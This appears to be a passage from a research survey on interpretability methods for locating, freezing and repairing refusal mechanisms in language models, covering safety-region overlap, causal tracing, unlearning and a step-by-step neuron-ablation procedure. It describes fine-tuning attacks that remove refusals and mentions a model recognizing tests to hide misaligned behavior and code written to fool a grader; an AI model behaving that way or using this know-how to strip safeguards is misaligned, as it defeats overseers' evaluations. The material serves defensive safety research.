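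In the experiment, AI agents read the original transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, but none of these did better than an agent with only the transcript, across two target models and three families of agents. The tools' outputs usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, both of which were already in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

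Anthropic uses such tools in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on the tools are only suggestive. They also note that most of the behaviors they tested were simple, while system cards often deal with more complex ones, such as code written to fool a grader. The result isn't evidence against using the tools to flag signs of concealment, which is a different task from predicting what an edit will do.

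### Protecting needs a test of the protection

One way to protect refusals during fine-tuning is to freeze the components that produce them, keeping their weights fixed while the rest of the model trains. Choosing which components to freeze requires evidence about sets of components. If two heads are interchangeable, ablating either one alone has no effect, so a team that tested them one at a time would freeze neither, and training could then damage both.

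Even a complete list may not be enough, because training can add something that works against the frozen components. Let the refusal score be

$$y = 4B + C + U - 3$$

where $U$ is a component that starts at 0. A team freezes $B$ and $C$, so the score on harmful prompts is still 1. If training then moves $U$ to $-2$ on those prompts, the score falls to $-1$ and the model complies, with every frozen weight intact. Freezing a component also doesn't protect the inputs it receives from components that are still training.

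*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports this kind of failure in real models. The researchers froze the early layers that their tests had linked to refusal, 18 of 32 in one case, and let an attacker train the others, but this did not preserve refusal. Freezing the band of layers that an earlier method had recommended left the refusal rate at 0% to 1% under full fine-tuning. The proportion of unsafe responses fell, however, so anyone measuring only unsafe content could have concluded that freezing had preserved refusals.

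Freezing worked better against light fine-tuning. It kept refusals near their original level in two of four models and partly preserved them in the other two. In all four, average refusal was higher than when the researchers froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the model. This comparison controls for the fact that freezing any 18 layers leaves the attacker with less to train.

Another option is to constrain the model's representations instead of restricting which weights may change. *RefusalGuard* (2026) keeps refusal-related patterns in the residual stream stable while the weights adapt to a new task. For several model families, it reports substantially better safety after fine-tuning and competitive performance on the new task.

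### How far lists of safety components agree

Freezing also requires a dependable list. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether four published methods find the same "safety region" when they use different data. For each method, the researchers assembled ten datasets of harmful requests, produced a region from each, and measured the overlap of all ten:

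$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}$$

The measure, intersection over union, is 1 if all ten sets are identical and 0 if no component appears in every set. The researchers then applied the same method to ordinary requests to find a "utility region", removed its components from every safety region, and measured the overlap again.

| Method | What it ranks, and by what | Overlap | Overlap without utility region |
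|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights, by change in loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights, by change in output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons, by change in internal activity when removed | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights of an added safety-training update, by size | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs. SNIP and Wanda come from the same paper and count as one method. The fourth published method, SafeLayer, selects whole layers. Li and colleagues could not reproduce its final step or use the method to find a unique set of safety layers.

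Most of the overlaps lie between 0.28 and 0.72, and Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. The results vary with the dataset even for methods that are closer to interventions than correlational scores are, such as SNIP, which estimates how sensitive the loss is to each weight, and SafeNeuron, which measures what changes when a neuron is removed.

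However, intersecting ten sets is a strict test. Suppose there is a true core of 1,000 neurons, and each list contains a random 95% of them and nothing else. Any two lists then overlap by about 0.9, but all ten overlap by only $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.6. A figure of 0.6 is therefore compatible with close agreement between pairs. It is also far above chance, since ten random lists of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing.

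The drop in overlap after removing the utility region is more worrying. It means that the removed components were identified more consistently across datasets than the rest of the safety region, so the most stable part of each region consists disproportionately of components that the model also uses for ordinary requests. Freezing those components could interfere with learning the new task, and the rest of the region depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

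The source of the prompts matters too. In the SafeNeuron test on Llama-3-8B, nine of the ten datasets came from one collection and the tenth from another. Adding the last of the nine reduced the overlap, excluding the utility region, by 3.3%. When the dataset from the other collection was added last instead, the overlap fell by 23.7%. A team that drew all its samples from one collection would have thought its list was nearly settled.

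Lists with low overlap can still be correct, because different sets of components can work equally well when components are redundant. If two heads are interchangeable, a method might select $R_1$ with one dataset and $R_2$ with another. The overlap would be zero even though either head is enough to make the model refuse. Li and colleagues leave the relation between overlap and actual safety to future research. The direct test would be to freeze or ablate the region identified with one dataset and measure refusals on the others.

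Published results on freezing also conflict. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing preserved safety during fine-tuning and one in which it did not. Differences in how heavily the models were fine-tuned might explain some of this, since freezing preserved safety much better when fine-tuning was light.

### Repair needs the effect of the edit

Repair changes the model, so the most relevant evidence is what the planned change does. Suppose fine-tuning has cut $B$'s effect on the refusal score from 4 per unit to zero. A team could restore that effect or raise $C$ by 2.

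| Change | Score on harmful prompts | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Restore $B$'s effect | 1 | −1 |
| Raise $C$ by 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both edits bring the refusals back, even though $C$ was never damaged. Raising $C$ also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The team could know where the damage occurred and still not know that editing $C$ restores refusals, or how well a particular edit to $B$ would work in a real network.

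In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap between locating facts and changing them. They measured how much each group of layers contributes to the right answer using causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Lu and colleagues later applied to experts. They then used the editing method ROME to make GPT-J give a false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers with large tracing effects.

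Across 652 facts, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so this comparison had little variation to explain. The broader tests are therefore more convincing. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

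Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. Causal tracing shows which activity carries a fact during a run, but it doesn't show where an edit would best change the answer. They do not conclude that the method is wrong. A successful edit at some location is also weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

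Later work suggests that location may matter more for whether an edit lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the components that look up a fact rather than those that later extract it for the answer. Editing only the extraction components could leave the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker might find another way to extract it.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested how much location matters, using models in which they knew where the information was stored. They trained the models on invented people's personal details and let the details of each group of people change only a random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three methods for making a model forget. They measured precision as the chance that a method's changes would rank a weight that stored the details above one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

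SimNPO did best of the three methods on email addresses but scored only 0.515, even though the model's answers suggested that it had forgotten the addresses. A simple method that received the true locations scored 0.915. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on other people's details and tried to extract the forgotten addresses. The model edited with the true locations leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, though, the SimNPO model resisted extraction just as well.

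These results fit those of Hase and colleagues, since edits in the wrong place again changed the answers. They also suggest that tracing may be a poor guide partly because current methods fail to find the right weights, rather than because those weights don't matter. But Boglioni and colleagues forced the information into a small set of weights, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not confine it this way.

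The responsible components can also change during the repair. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer general questions. They updated either all the weights, 800 components that a causal search had identified, or 800 random components. Updating the identified components gave better accuracy than updating all the weights, but no substantial advantage over updating random ones. Results improved when they chose the components that mattered after an earlier round of fine-tuning, which suggests the original list was out of date.

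The identified components worked slightly better than random ones for removing biological knowledge (0.736 against 0.716 on a measure of forgetting). Chen and colleagues attribute this to MLPs, which they say hold most of this knowledge and change roles less than attention heads do. Refusals involve both MLPs and attention heads, so it is unclear which pattern they would follow.

A repair's side effects depend on the rest of the model too. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the forgetting methods fixed and changed only the model. Results were consistently better in models where the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep shared less internal structure. Because safety and utility regions overlap so much, a team that repairs refusals should expect some effect on other abilities.

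### When success at a task is enough

Some researchers think a team can skip most questions about mechanism if a method works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, recommends choosing a measurable proxy task, judging methods by their results on it, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. Researchers didn't need a complete account of the model to subtract a direction associated with this recognition, which raised the rate of misaligned behavior to about 8%.

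The DeepMind team based its advice partly on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving them on measures such as how accurately they reconstruct a model's activity, but found it hard to say what the improvements meant. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

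Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Their example is model edits that revert when somebody rephrases the question. In their view, causal analysis helps researchers work out which assumptions must hold for a result to carry over, and what failure to expect if those assumptions don't hold.

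The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also requires success on a proxy to increase confidence about the real goal. How much causal evidence a team needs depends on how it would learn of a failure. Users will notice if an edit meant to reduce needless refusals stops working, and the team can try again. But if a protection fails only on a new jailbreak for weapons instructions, the team may not find out until somebody has used it, so good results on familiar prompts are not enough. WildGuard, for example, did well on ordinary tests, and its weakness became clear only when researchers changed one sentence and kept everything else the same.

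### A procedure from prompts to a tested set

Suppose a team wants to find the neurons behind refusals in a model that declines 95% of harmful requests. The numbers below are invented.

1. Write 300 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and set 100 pairs aside for testing. Matching topic, structure and length catches neurons that respond to one of these instead of harm.
2. Score every neuron on the other 200 pairs and keep the top 500, along with 100 chosen at random from the rest. The correlational screen catches no causal errors, but it makes the next step affordable. The random 100 help to reveal whether the screen misses many important neurons. If none of them affects refusals, up to about 3% of the neurons below the cut-off still could.
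3. Patch each selected neuron's activity from the harmless request into the run on the harmful one. Do the same with 300 control neurons from the same layers with similar activity. Patching catches neurons that track harm without affecting refusals, and the controls catch effects that any disturbance would produce. Suppose 60 neurons stand out.
4. Ablate the 60 together, and compare the result with random sets of the same size. Suppose refusals fall to 70%, while no random set brings them below 92%. Joint ablation catches neurons that look unimportant one at a time. Then repeat the screen and the patching with the 60 still ablated. Suppose this finds 25 more neurons, and ablating all 85 lowers refusals to 35%. Repeated rounds catch backups, as well as neurons that narrowly missed the first screen.
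5. Ablate the 85 neurons on the reserved pairs and on harmful requests from other sources, and have a judge read the full responses. If refusals fall to 35% on the reserved pairs but only to 80% on the other requests, much of the effect is specific to the original prompts. If stock refusal phrases disappear but the judge still counts refusals, the neurons mainly control wording.
6. Test the ablated model on harmless requests and unrelated tasks. This catches a model that has stopped refusing because it can no longer write a sensible response.

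A team building a monitor can skip the interventions in steps 3, 4 and 6, but it should test the monitor on new requests, count false alarms on harmless ones, and repeat both tests whenever the model changes. To protect refusals, the team should freeze the 85 neurons, fine-tune the rest of the model lightly and heavily, and compare the results with freezing 85 random neurons from the same layers. To repair refusals, the team should make the planned edit, try the same kind of edit elsewhere in the model for comparison, and measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests. It should then train the model a little further and measure again, because the edit's effect may not last.
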